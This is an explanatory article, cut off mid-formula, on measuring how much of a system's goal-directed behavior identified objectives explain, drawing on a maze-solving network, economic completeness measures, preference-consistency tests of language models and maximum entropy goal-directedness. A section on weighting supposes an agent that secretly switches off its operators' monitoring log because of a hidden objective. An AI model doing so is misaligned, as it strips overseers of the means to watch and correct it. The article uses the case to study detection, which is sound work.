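# Which behavior counts as goal-directed when measuring how much identified goals explain

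## What a claim of explanatory coverage says and what it divides by

Interpretability researchers examine the inside of trained neural networks to work out what they compute, and some look for goals. A goal they say they have found in a system is an *identified objective*, and the share of the system's goal-directed behavior that its identified objectives explain is their *coverage*. Suppose researchers study a network that steers a mouse through mazes, find a "reach the cheese" objective inside it, and report that it explains 90% of the network's goal-directed behavior.

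The 90% figure is invented, but the network is a real one that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. An earlier team had trained it to steer a mouse through mazes, with a reward for reaching the cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the block and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a square they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of those runs.

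Researchers who count all 5,239 runs as goal-directed can credit "reach the cheese" with at most 71.4% of them, since a run may end at the cheese for some other reason. Researchers who regard the trips to the corner as a leftover of training rather than goal pursuit will exclude the runs that ended elsewhere and get 100% for the same mouse. Mini and colleagues side with the first group, since they describe the network as pursuing several goals, depending on the maze. A figure like "90%" is therefore meaningless unless researchers say which behavior they counted.

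Written as a fraction, the claim is:

coverage = (counted behavior that the identified objectives explain) ÷ (all counted behavior)

*Counted behavior* is the behavior that a definition counts as goal-directed. If a definition counts 500 of a network's 1,000 recorded moves and the objective explains 450 of those, coverage is 90%. A looser definition might count 800 moves, of which the objective explains 480, and coverage drops to 60%. The numerator changes along with the denominator because it includes only explained moves that the definition counts. Coverage also depends on what "explain" means. Economists have the same problem when they evaluate theories. One of their measures, completeness, divides a model's reduction in prediction error by the largest reduction possible.

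Dividing by all behavior, which avoids having to define goal-directed behavior, can push coverage down or up. Coverage falls because the network picks each move partly at random, from probabilities it computes at that step, and even complete knowledge of its goals wouldn't explain the random part of the choice. It also falls because the total includes reflexes, which an animal or a machine would produce whatever its goal. Coverage rises when goals share a route. The mazes have no loops, so until the decision square the way to the cheese is also the way to the corner, and every efficient step along it fits both goals equally well. A long shared corridor therefore adds many moves to the count explained by "reach the cheese", although those moves are no evidence of which goal is at work.

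Dividing by whatever the objective explains is worse, because the numerator and denominator are then the same and coverage is 100% for any objective, including a wrong one. Hardly anyone would do this openly, but researchers can end up doing it when they look at the cases their objective misses and decide afterwards that those were never goal-directed. Removing the trips to the corner is legitimate if a definition fixed beforehand excludes them, but not if the only reason is that they did not end at the cheese.

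### Policies, goals, habits and heuristics

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a system picks an action in each situation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes it as π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h of everything the system has seen and done. At one fork, the mouse's policy might be to go up with probability 0.8, go right with probability 0.15, and otherwise stay put or turn back. A *utility function* scores outcomes by how well they satisfy a goal. For "reach the cheese", it could give 10 to every run that ends at the cheese and 0 to all others. The network earned these same points in training, but training on a reward does not guarantee that the network learns the matching goal, as the trips to the corner show.

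A *habit* is a response that a cue triggers because the response was rewarded there before, regardless of what its outcome is worth now. The mouse is acting from habit if it turns toward the top right at a familiar-looking fork only because such turns used to be rewarded, and would do so even with the cheese in plain view on the left. A *heuristic* is a fixed rule, such as "keep to the right-hand wall", that often serves a goal without requiring the mouse to weigh the consequences of its actions. In a maze without loops, following this rule eventually leads the mouse past every square, so it will find the cheese without comparing routes or knowing where the cheese is.

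A goal and a habit can produce the same moves, which makes it hard to count goal-directed behavior. In the training mazes, a mouse that wanted cheese and a mouse that habitually ran to the top right would have ended up in the same small block of squares.

### Looking at what a system does or at how it computes

Researchers can define goal-directedness by what a system does (a *behavioral* definition) or by how it computes its actions (a *mechanistic* definition). Under the behavioral definition, they can consider what the system does in situations they have observed or in others they could set up. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* links this definition to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. The mechanistic definition concerns how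 an agent represents and uses a goal.

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) compares two tic-tac-toe programs that play identically under the normal rules. One searches through the possible continuations and picks the best move, and the other looks up its move in a table. Under a mechanistic definition, only the searching program is goal-directed, while a behavioral definition limited to ordinary games must classify both the same way. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly but the table plays terribly. A behavioral definition can therefore distinguish the two programs if it also covers games nobody has played yet.

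Most coverage claims mix the two approaches, because they use an objective found inside the network to explain its outward behavior. Mini and colleagues looked at 128 channels, which are grids of numbers halfway through the network, and picked out by eye eleven whose high values followed the cheese around the maze. They then replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% of cases when it was in the same place. This is good evidence that the channels affect where the mouse goes, but weaker evidence of a goal, because a channel that merely records where the cheese is would pass the same test.

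Defining the denominator mechanistically as well would mean counting as goal-directed only the behavior that runs through the network's goal machinery. If the only machinery anyone has found is that of the identified objective, this amounts to dividing by whatever the objective explains. Goals also may not sit in recognizable parts of a network. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up to the maze work using an agent with several targets, reports no channels that specialize in one of them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue more generally in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that different systems can carry out the same goal in radically different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at telling which task each had learned. That is a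 severe test, on toy networks and raw weights, and the maze channels show that looking at a network's activity can reveal more.

Even if the denominator is defined by behavior, researchers can still examine a system's internal structure. Adam Shimi had earlier defended a purely behavioral account, but in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* he clarified that what matters is the range of behaviors a goal-directed system could show. Examining a system's structure may still be the only practical way to find out what it would do.

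### From an open question to a set of measures

Shah wrote in 2018 that "it's not clear how to categorize behavior as goal-directed vs. not", and much of the later AI discussion starts from there. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah rejected the obvious proposal, which was to call behavior goal-directed if it maximizes some utility function. One example is a robot that constantly twitches. A utility function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches that occurred, and 0 to everything else, fits the robot perfectly. If such functions count as goals, all behavior is goal-directed and a single "goal" explains all of it, which is another way to reach an uninformative 100%.

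In January 2021 Shimi, Campolo and Collman published a literature review that drew five tests for a definition out of earlier writing, without endorsing all of them:

- **Goals.** The possible goals must be a narrower class than all utility functions, or something else entirely.
- **Explainability.** Explaining a system by its goals should predict it better than a mechanical explanation does, and the advantage should grow with goal-directedness.
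- **Generalization.** A more goal-directed system should adapt better when its surroundings change.
- **Far-sightedness.** It should take longer-term consequences into account, a demand the reviewers found mostly in work on AI safety.
- **Competence.** It should pursue its goal more efficiently, but it needs only a minimum of ability to achieve it. A bad chess player can be trying to win just as much as a good one.

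Shah, commenting on a draft, thought explainability was a reasonable account of what people mean by goals but doubted that it was very informative about the risks of AI, which were the reason for wanting a definition. A more basic problem for measuring coverage is that the five tests grade whole systems by degree, while a denominator requires deciding whether to count each run or move, or how much weight to give it. For example, a mouse that passes all five tests may still take half its turns out of habit.

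Researchers then proposed formal measures. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) defined maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score for how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy. The same year, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera objected that the most rigorous definitions were hard to compute in realistic settings, and proposed another. In 2025 Everitt and colleagues published a measure that takes a system's abilities into account. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such scores describe the fit between a system and the formal model someone has chosen for it, and cannot be objective. If they are right, a coverage figure can still be useful, but only if it is reported with its definition. In September 2026 Levine still treated a mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as work to be done, and pointed out that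 the same behavior is compatible with many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world.

Behavioral definitions of goal-directedness are of four kinds. The first counts behavior as goal-directed to the extent that assuming the goal predicts it better than chance. The second is stricter and counts behavior only where the goal explains it better than a fixed rule that maps situations to actions. The third measures how fully a system uses the skills it has shown elsewhere to pursue a goal, so that lack of skill is not mistaken for lack of interest in the goal. The fourth, used in devaluation tests in animal psychology, counts an action only if it changes once its result loses its value or no longer depends on the action.

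### Whether published results state their denominator

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers specify the behavior and the distribution of inputs they are explaining, and report how much error the explanation leaves. Practice varies, and *Pando* (2026) describes evaluation in the field as fragmented. *Pando* is a benchmark that scores interpretability methods by how much they improve predictions of unseen behavior over methods that don't use the model's internals. Two papers that look for goals, or for the beliefs and plans behind them, inside a network show how this variation affects claims of coverage, though they may not represent the field.

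Mini and colleagues describe their samples exactly, but their main text does not report what share of goal-directed behavior their account explains. They predict whether the mouse will reach the cheese from three distances in the maze with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% from always guessing that it will. This accuracy is not a measure of coverage, because the eleven channels play no part in the prediction. Editing all eleven channels steered the mouse to chosen squares somewhat better than editing one, and moving the cheese worked better still. They conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. By their own evidence, then, their account of the cheese goal is incomplete, but they do not say what fraction is missing.

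*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The researchers told a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to walk to a goal square on a grid, and trained a decoder to read the model's rough map of the grid from its internal activity. Their main figure explicitly divides by every action along a path, and on average 82.5% of those actions were optimal on the decoded map. A second figure divides by only the actions that were mistakes on the real grid, and 57.9% of those were optimal on the decoded map. Neither figure is a share of goal-directed behavior, because the researchers applied no definition to decide which actions to count.

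One of their side experiments shows the effect of such a decision. They put a useless key on the grid, with no door to open. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward it. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. "Reach the goal square" explains 97.2% of the moves if the detours count as goal-directed, and roughly 99.3% if a definition excludes them as habit. The choice hardly matters here because the model made so few mistakes. The mouse ended up somewhere other than the cheese in more than a quarter of its runs, so the same kind of exclusion would raise its figure from 71.4% to 100%.

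## How the coverage ratio is built: units, baseline and ceiling

Raw accuracy is a poor measure of how much behavior an objective explains, because some behavior is much easier to predict than others. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of predictions that are right 55% of the time, which is very good for whether a share price will rise or fall but very poor for the motion of a planet.

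Their solution is the best-developed measure of this kind. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define the *completeness* of a theory as

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) ÷ (baseline error − irreducible error)

Each error is an average over cases not used to fit the theory. The *baseline error* is the error of a naive rule, such as guessing at random. The *irreducible error* is the error of the best possible rule given the same information. A theory scores 0% if it predicts no better than the baseline and 100% if it predicts as well as the best possible rule.

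At the fork described earlier, the mouse has four possible moves and goes up with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.15. Random guessing among the four moves is wrong 75% of the time. If the cheese is up, the objective "reach the cheese" predicts up and is wrong 20% of the time. No rule that predicts a single move can do better, so the irreducible error is also 20% and completeness is (75 − 20) ÷ (75 − 20), or 100%. The random part of the mouse's choice no longer counts against the objective. If the cheese is on the right, the same objective predicts right and is wrong 85% of the time, so its completeness is −18%.

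### Estimating the ceiling

The irreducible error is hard to find because nobody knows the best possible rule. When an experiment repeats each situation many times, Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it with a lookup table, a simple machine-learning method that stores the best single prediction for each situation. They split the data at random into ten parts, build the table from nine, measure its error on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. They test the theory the same way, so memorizing the training data doesn't help either one. As a check, they tried a second algorithm based on decision trees, whose error was close to the table's but never lower.

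If situations rarely repeat, the table has too little data on each one, and researchers have to use a more general machine-learning model instead. That model may miss patterns that the best rule would use, which would make the theory look more complete than it is.

AI researchers have an advantage here. A network like the maze solver computes a probability for every move, so anyone who can run it can read the best possible prediction from its output. An agent built on a language model almost never has the same history twice, which rules out a lookup table, but researchers can restart it from the same point many times and count how often it takes each action.

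The ceiling also depends on what information the rule may use. A rule that uses only the mouse's position has a larger irreducible error than one that also uses the path the mouse took. If the rule could also use the random numbers the program draws when it picks a move, it could predict every move, and the irreducible error would be zero. A completeness figure is therefore meaningful only for a stated set of information.

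### Lotteries, games and imitation coin flips

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to three kinds of human behavior. In the first, 179 students stated the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of each of 50 lotteries. The theory was cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and judge gains and losses from a reference point. In the second, people made their first move in a game with three options per player. In the theory used there, players differ in how many steps of reasoning they take about their opponent. In the third, people typed strings of eight heads and tails that were supposed to look random, and the researchers used two theories to predict the eighth from the first seven. In both theories, people switch between heads and tails too often.

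| Behavior | Baseline error | Theory's error | Irreducible error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| First moves, games where no option is always worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First moves, games where cooperating pays much better | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| First moves, games with a clear best reply to a random opponent | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
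| Imitating coin flips, older theory | 0.25 | 0.2494 | 0.2441 | 10% |
| Imitating coin flips, newer theory | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The errors are squared distances for lotteries and coin flips, and the share of wrong predictions for games. Most of prospect theory's error of 68.43 comes from people valuing the same lottery differently, which no rule that knows only the lottery could predict. The newer coin-flip theory cuts the error by 0.0008, about a third of one percent of the baseline. The best possible rule cuts it by 0.0059, so the theory achieves 14% of the possible reduction. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) used a forerunner of the measure in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* and put the existing theories at roughly 15%.

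How complete a theory appears depends heavily on the choice of experiments. The same theory is 68% complete in two sets of games and 97% complete in the third, where one option has a clear advantage against a random opponent. An economist who ran only games of the third kind would conclude that the theory was nearly complete. Coverage of an agent's behavior has the same weakness. In mazes like those used in training, "reach the cheese" would score close to 100% even for a mouse that was only heading for the corner.

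The ratio also depends on the baseline, and changing the baseline can alter a weak theory's score much more than a strong one's. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, scores several theories on 25 of the lotteries against a baseline that guesses halfway between the two prizes. By this measure, the rule "people value a lottery at its average payout" is 49% complete. Fudenberg and colleagues used that rule as their baseline, which gives it 0% by definition. Einsiedler's error figures imply that prospect theory is 97% complete against the halfway guess and about 95% complete against the average payout.

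For the mouse, guessing at random among all moves is a very weak baseline. With it, "reach the cheese" gets credit for every step along a corridor, where the only alternatives are to stop or turn back. Using a baseline that predicts the mouse will keep moving forward removes that credit.

### Hypotheses flexible enough to fit anything

A theory that allows every possible link between situations and behavior is fully complete but empty, because no behavior could contradict it. The utility function tailored to the twitching robot is an extreme case. Testing on new data would reveal its flaw, since a function fitted to yesterday's twitches doesn't help predict tomorrow's. Other loosely constrained goal hypotheses can pass such a test. Suppose researchers allow the mouse a different goal in every maze and infer each goal from earlier runs in the same maze. If the mouse repeats its routes, this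 hypothesis will predict them well whether or not the mouse has any goals.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, designed a measure called *restrictiveness* to detect this. They generate random data sets that satisfy a few basic limits, such as that people prefer more money to less. Then they fit the theory to each data set as closely as possible, divide the remaining error by the baseline's error, and average the results. A theory that fits all the generated data perfectly scores 0, and one that fits them no better than the baseline scores 1.

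Prospect theory scored 0.29, meaning it was 71% complete on invented data, compared with 95% on real people's answers in the same paper. Much of its success therefore comes from its flexibility. Dropping the parameter for how quickly extra money loses its value reduced completeness from 95% to 91% on real data, but from 71% to 51% on invented data. The simpler version is better evidence about how people judge risk, because it loses little accuracy and rules out far more possible answers.

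The same test would work on an agent. Researchers could invent policies for the mouse by picking a random way forward at every fork, then see how well each goal hypothesis fits them. "Reach the cheese" would fit badly, since most of these policies lead somewhere else. The hypothesis with a separate goal for each maze would fit perfectly, because in a maze without loops, a mouse that never turns back always ends at a dead end, which the researchers can call its goal.

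Completeness and restrictiveness are separate measures, so they don't settle which theory to prefer when one is more complete and the other more restrictive. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines them by treating a theory as a way to compress data. Good predictions shorten the description of the data, and flexibility lengthens it. Completeness then becomes the share of the available compression that the theory achieves, which already accounts for its flexibility.

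This is stricter than counting parameters. Cueva compares two theories of risky choice that have two parameters each but complexity penalties of 1.88 and 5.12, because the second can produce a much wider range of behavior. On data simulated from the simpler theory, standard criteria that count parameters identified that theory only 48% of the time, no better than chance, while the compression score identified it 99% of the time. Counting the goals in a hypothesis is probably an equally poor measure of its flexibility.

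Einsiedler objects instead that completeness scores the version of a theory that best fits people in the same experiment. Prospect theory scores 0.972 this way. It scores 0.641 when its parameters are drawn from the range that earlier studies support rather than fitted to the new data, so about a third of the fitted score came from the fitting. When the parameters are drawn uniformly from all the values the theory allows, it scores −0.495, which is worse than guessing halfway between the prizes. Researchers who report coverage for a goal could avoid relying on such fitting by stating beforehand the goal and how strongly they expect it to steer the system.

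### Counting moves, routes or runs

A lottery is a natural unit, but researchers have to decide how to divide an agent's behavior into units. They can count single actions, trajectories (the full sequence of actions in a run) or episodes (complete runs, judged by how they end).

Suppose a run takes 40 moves and a hypothesis predicts each move correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors. The hypothesis then explains 98% of actions but predicts the whole trajectory in only about 45% of runs (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). It might still explain the outcome of every episode, since a mouse that makes a move the hypothesis didn't predict can turn around and reach the cheese.

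Counting actions can also give a higher ratio than counting episodes. If every run in the maze experiment had 40 efficient moves, 30 before the routes split at the decision square and 10 after it, "reach the cheese" would fit all 40 moves in the successful runs and 30 of the 40 in the others. The goal would then fit 93% of actions but only 71.4% of episodes, the share of runs that reached the cheese.

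Actions show where a hypothesis fails and supply the most data, but many of them are not real choices. Scoring whole episodes avoids that problem but ignores how the agent got to the end. A mouse that wandered at random and stumbled on the cheese would count as a success. Scoring trajectories would reveal the wandering, but it would also lower a hypothesis's score for failing to predict which of two equally good routes the agent took. For most coverage claims, the best unit is probably the action at points where competing hypotheses predict different things, like the decision square. Researchers should also report the result for whole episodes.

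Researchers must also choose between predicting what an agent usually does and predicting each thing it does. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the irreducible error is always zero when predicting the most common move in a game, but can be large when predicting each player's move. Similarly, someone could know that 71.4% of runs end at the cheese without being able to predict which ones.

### Weighting by frequency or by importance

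Completeness already weights situations. Einsiedler proves that a theory's overall score is a weighted average of its scores in the separate situations, where each weight is how often the situation occurs multiplied by how much the best possible rule improves on the baseline there. If the baseline assumes that the mouse keeps moving forward in corridors, and it nearly always does, even the best rule can hardly improve on the baseline, so those moves hardly count. The lottery data contain a less obvious weighting. Their errors are measured in squared money, so lotteries with large prizes tend to count for more, even though nobody decided that they should.

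Counting every decision equally is misleading when a rare decision matters a great deal. Imagine an agent that makes 10,000 decisions while managing a company's computers. In 9,999 of them, it does the work it was given. In the other, it switches off the log its operators use to monitor it, because of a second objective that nobody has identified. That decision makes up 0.01% of the denominator, so researchers who know only about the agent's objective of doing its assigned work can correctly report 99.99% coverage.

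They may not even see the exception. If the opportunity comes up at random once in 10,000 decisions on average, a sample of 1,000 decisions has less than a 10% chance of including it.

Weighting by importance can change the figure greatly. If switching off the log counts as much as 1,000 routine decisions, coverage falls to 91%. If it counts as much as the other 9,999 combined, coverage is 50%. Someone has to choose the weight, since no measurement of the agent can determine it. Einsiedler's framework makes the choice explicit by letting the analyst sort situations into groups and set how much each group matters. Within a group, frequency and room for improvement still determine the weights.

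Importance weights also make the coverage figure sensitive to single errors. If one decision has half the total weight, misjudging why the agent made it can move coverage from 50% to 100%. Researchers who use such weights need to recreate the critical situation many times, with variations, instead of waiting for it to occur. They should also fix the weights before looking at the results and publish the unweighted figure alongside the weighted one. Coverage of 99.99% is reassuring about an agent's routine work, but it is very weak evidence that the agent has no dangerous objective.

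### Predictable habits

Completeness has a more basic limitation as a measure of coverage, because its ceiling is all predictable behavior, including habits. If a mouse turned right at every fork out of habit, a lookup table could easily predict its turns, and the rule "it turns right" would be 100% complete without mentioning a goal.

Suppose a mouse passes 100 forks with two exits each. At 60 it takes the exit toward the cheese because it is pursuing the cheese. At the other 40 it turns right out of habit, and half of those turns also lead toward the cheese. "Reach the cheese" therefore predicts 80 choices correctly and 20 incorrectly. Random guessing would get 50 wrong and a perfect rule would get none wrong, so completeness is (50 − 20) ÷ (50 − 0), or 60%, even though the objective explains every goal-directed choice the mouse made.

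Geneticists can use twin studies to estimate how much of a trait is inherited before they have identified any of the genes involved. Fudenberg and colleagues compare the role of that estimate to that of their ceiling. Individual genes often explain far less than the twin estimate, sometimes ten times less, and the gap shows how much geneticists have yet to find. A coverage claim needs a similar total for goal-directed behavior, one that doesn't depend on which goals researchers have already found. In the example, that requires a definition that includes the 60 forks and excludes the 40, which the completeness formula doesn't provide.

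## Counting behavior that a goal predicts

The least demanding definition counts choices as goal-directed if they are consistent with some goal. Economists use it to study shoppers. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, they infer that she prefers A to B. If she later buys B when she could have afforded C, and then C when she could have afforded A, her choices form a cycle, and no ranking of the three baskets fits them all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts Afriat's 1967 proof that some utility function fits a finite set of purchases if and only if the set passes a test for such cycles.

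Most real shoppers fail such a test somewhere, so it is more useful to measure how consistent they are than to pass or fail them. Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, looked for the fewest purchases that must be removed to eliminate every cycle. The *Houtman–Maks index* is the share of purchases that remains. Removing any one of the three purchases above breaks the cycle, so the index is two thirds. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) lists several rival indices and adopts this one for survey answers, because it is a plain count and needs no assumptions about the shape of budgets. The denominator of coverage also requires a count of choices.

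The index gives the number of choices to count but not which ones. Suppose researchers identify an objective that ranks A above B and B above C, and it explains the first two of three purchases. Deleting the third purchase gives 100% coverage, while deleting the first gives 50%, because the objective explains only one of the two that remain. Both deletions are equally small, which is why Houtman and Maks wrote an algorithm that lists all the smallest deletions, not just one. Their algorithm is too slow for large data sets. *Consistent subsets* (Heufer and Hjertstrand, 2015) offers two faster methods, but they find only the largest consistent subset.

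A high index can also arise by chance. When there are few choices, or the choices rarely involve the same options, even someone picking at random will seldom complete a cycle. Seror (2024) corrects for this in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*. He gave 39 language models 161 rounds of a survey on five moral questions, each time with 100 permitted combinations of answers, and compared each model's consistency with that of simulated respondents who chose at random from the same lists. No model was perfectly consistent, but seven were more consistent than at least 95% of their random counterparts. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have reached that level.

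### Preference consistency in language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), the best-known study of this kind, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them, with each pair shown in both orders. They then looked for cycles among triples of outcomes. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

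They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the gap between the two utilities into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit improved steadily with model size. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the same method on seven newer models, and the fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of choices that they had held back from the fitting. By the consistency standard, then, nearly all of these choices count as goal-directed.

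Later work gives three reasons to be careful with that conclusion, the first being that the remaining cycles are not all noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models make the same comparisons many times. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS-20B picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred the old woman to the athlete. Cycles like this were too large and too frequent to be explained by any single ranking plus random error, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. A mixture of several rankings, from which the model draws one each time, often predicted held-out choices better. For GPT-OSS-20B on these dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 3.86. Researchers who allow only one ranking therefore have to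 leave part of the cycle out of the behavior they count, but they could include all of it by allowing four.

A consistent ranking also doesn't always express a goal. In two of their tasks, Chawla and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. On each task, a single ranking was enough to account for the model's choices. These rankings reflect its beliefs about population and half-life, and aren't evidence that it wants cities to be large.

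The third reason is that consistency within a fixed list of choices may not extend beyond it. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so its rate of choosing A should never fall as A improves. GPT-5.4's rate followed this rule in 41.3% of 3,000 comparisons without reasoning and in 58.6% with reasoning. The rule is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure, but these results are still far lower than one might expect from a fit of over 90%.

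Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' preferred outcomes influence anything besides their choices. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund some outcome if their work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without seeing the outcome on offer. Work done for an outcome the writer ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well raised the win rate to 76.8%, so they had room to improve. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they wrote worse when the outcome was plainly harmful, so the offer did affect them. A ranking can therefore predict nearly all of a model's answers on a questionnaire without explaining how hard it works.

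### When a utility function may refer to actions

Testing for consistency is uninformative if the description of an option includes the action itself. A cycle can form only when the same option appears in more than one choice. A basket of groceries can appear in several choices, but "turning left at the third fork at 10:02" appears in only one. A record of such moves therefore cannot contain a cycle, and its Houtman–Maks index is 100% even if the mouse turned at random at every fork. A utility function tailored to those moves fits them perfectly, like the one for the twitching robot.

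MacDermott and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this problem: penalizing complicated utility functions, or letting utility depend only on chosen variables that exclude the system's actions, such as where the mouse ends up. They take the second approach, which works only if the chosen variables don't indirectly record the actions. If "where the mouse ends up" includes a log of every turn it took, a utility function can again reward exactly those turns.

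### From the intentional stance to a score

Even with that restriction, a goal that barely constrains behavior can still get a full score for consistency. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is stricter because it requires the goal to predict what the system does. The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance, which is useful when a thing is too complicated to predict from its physical make-up or its design. For Dennett, successful prediction is enough to justify talk of goals, so we can say the mouse wants cheese if assuming so predicts its moves, without having to find that desire inside it.

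To measure this, MacDermott and colleagues have to define what behavior a goal predicts. Their definition allows for imperfect pursuit, since a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, from the worst to the best, they take the most random policy that achieves it, called the *maximum-entropy policy*. Choosing the most random policy means the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does at getting cheese.

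When there is a single decision, these policies all have the form

π*(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) ÷ Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where s is the situation, d is an action, E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of taking it there, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the policy favors better actions. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it approaches always picking the best action. A negative β favors worse actions.

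The MEG of a policy π for a utility function U is then

MEG = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each, and E_π is the average over the system's actual behavior. The first logarithm is high when the goal-based prediction gives high probability to the action taken. The second is the score for guessing at random, so the difference measures how much the prediction improves on chance. The maximum is taken over levels of competence, so the score uses the one that predicts best. The score is 0 for a system that acts completely at random, and it reaches its upper limit, the sum of log n over all decisions, when the system always takes a uniquely best action.

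Multiplying all utilities by ten doesn't change the score, because the best β shrinks to a tenth. If researchers fixed β at 1, a mouse that always gets the cheese would seem more goal-directed merely because they had written the value of cheese as 2 instead of 1.

### A mouse that usually goes for the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese on its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can see which side the cheese is on and moves toward it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.

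The best-fitting prediction assigns probability 0.8 to moving toward the cheese, the same as the mouse's actual rate. The formula for π* gives that probability when exp(2β) = 4, so β = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69.

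Dividing 0.19 by 0.69 gives 28%, although the goal predicts 80% of the moves correctly. The ratio is below 100% only because the mouse's moves are partly random. Completeness instead divides by the largest gain that any prediction could achieve. Here that gain is also 0.19, because the fitted policy matches the mouse's policy exactly, so completeness is 100%.

| Probability of moving toward the cheese | MEG | Share of the maximum | Share of what is predictable |
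|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | undefined (0 ÷ 0) |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 3% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 28% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 53% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 92% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 100% | 100% |

The share of the maximum measures how strongly behavior depends on the goal, and a little randomness lowers it sharply. The share of what is predictable shows whether predicting the mouse requires anything besides the goal, which is closer to what coverage claims are about. This second share is 100% even for a mouse with only a faint preference for cheese, so researchers who report it should give the raw score too.

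The second ratio falls below 100% when the mouse's behavior has a regularity that the goal doesn't capture. Suppose the mouse always goes left when the cheese is on the left, but goes right only 60% of the time when the cheese is on the right. It still reaches the cheese 80% of the time, so its MEG is still 0.19. A rule that included the bias to the left would gain 0.36 over chance, so the goal accounts for only 54% of what is predictable.

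MEG gives the same score to a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time and a mouse that approaches it 80% of the time, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because either pattern is unlikely to be an accident. They note that making the score negative when the system does worse than chance would separate the two. The sign matters a great deal for coverage, since "reach the cheese" is the wrong objective to credit when a mouse avoids the cheese.

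The score is also 0 whenever the system cannot affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese. Its score for "reach the cheese" is 0, however purposefully it searches. They point out that 0 is also the highest possible score here, so it can hardly show that the mouse lacks the goal. In a coverage figure, such a search adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator.

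### Computing the score over many steps

With several decisions in a row, the value of a move depends on the moves that follow it. MacDermott and colleagues use an existing algorithm, soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. There, the value of an action is simply its expected utility. At each earlier step, its value is

Q(d, s) = E[ U now + (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q(d′, s′)) ]

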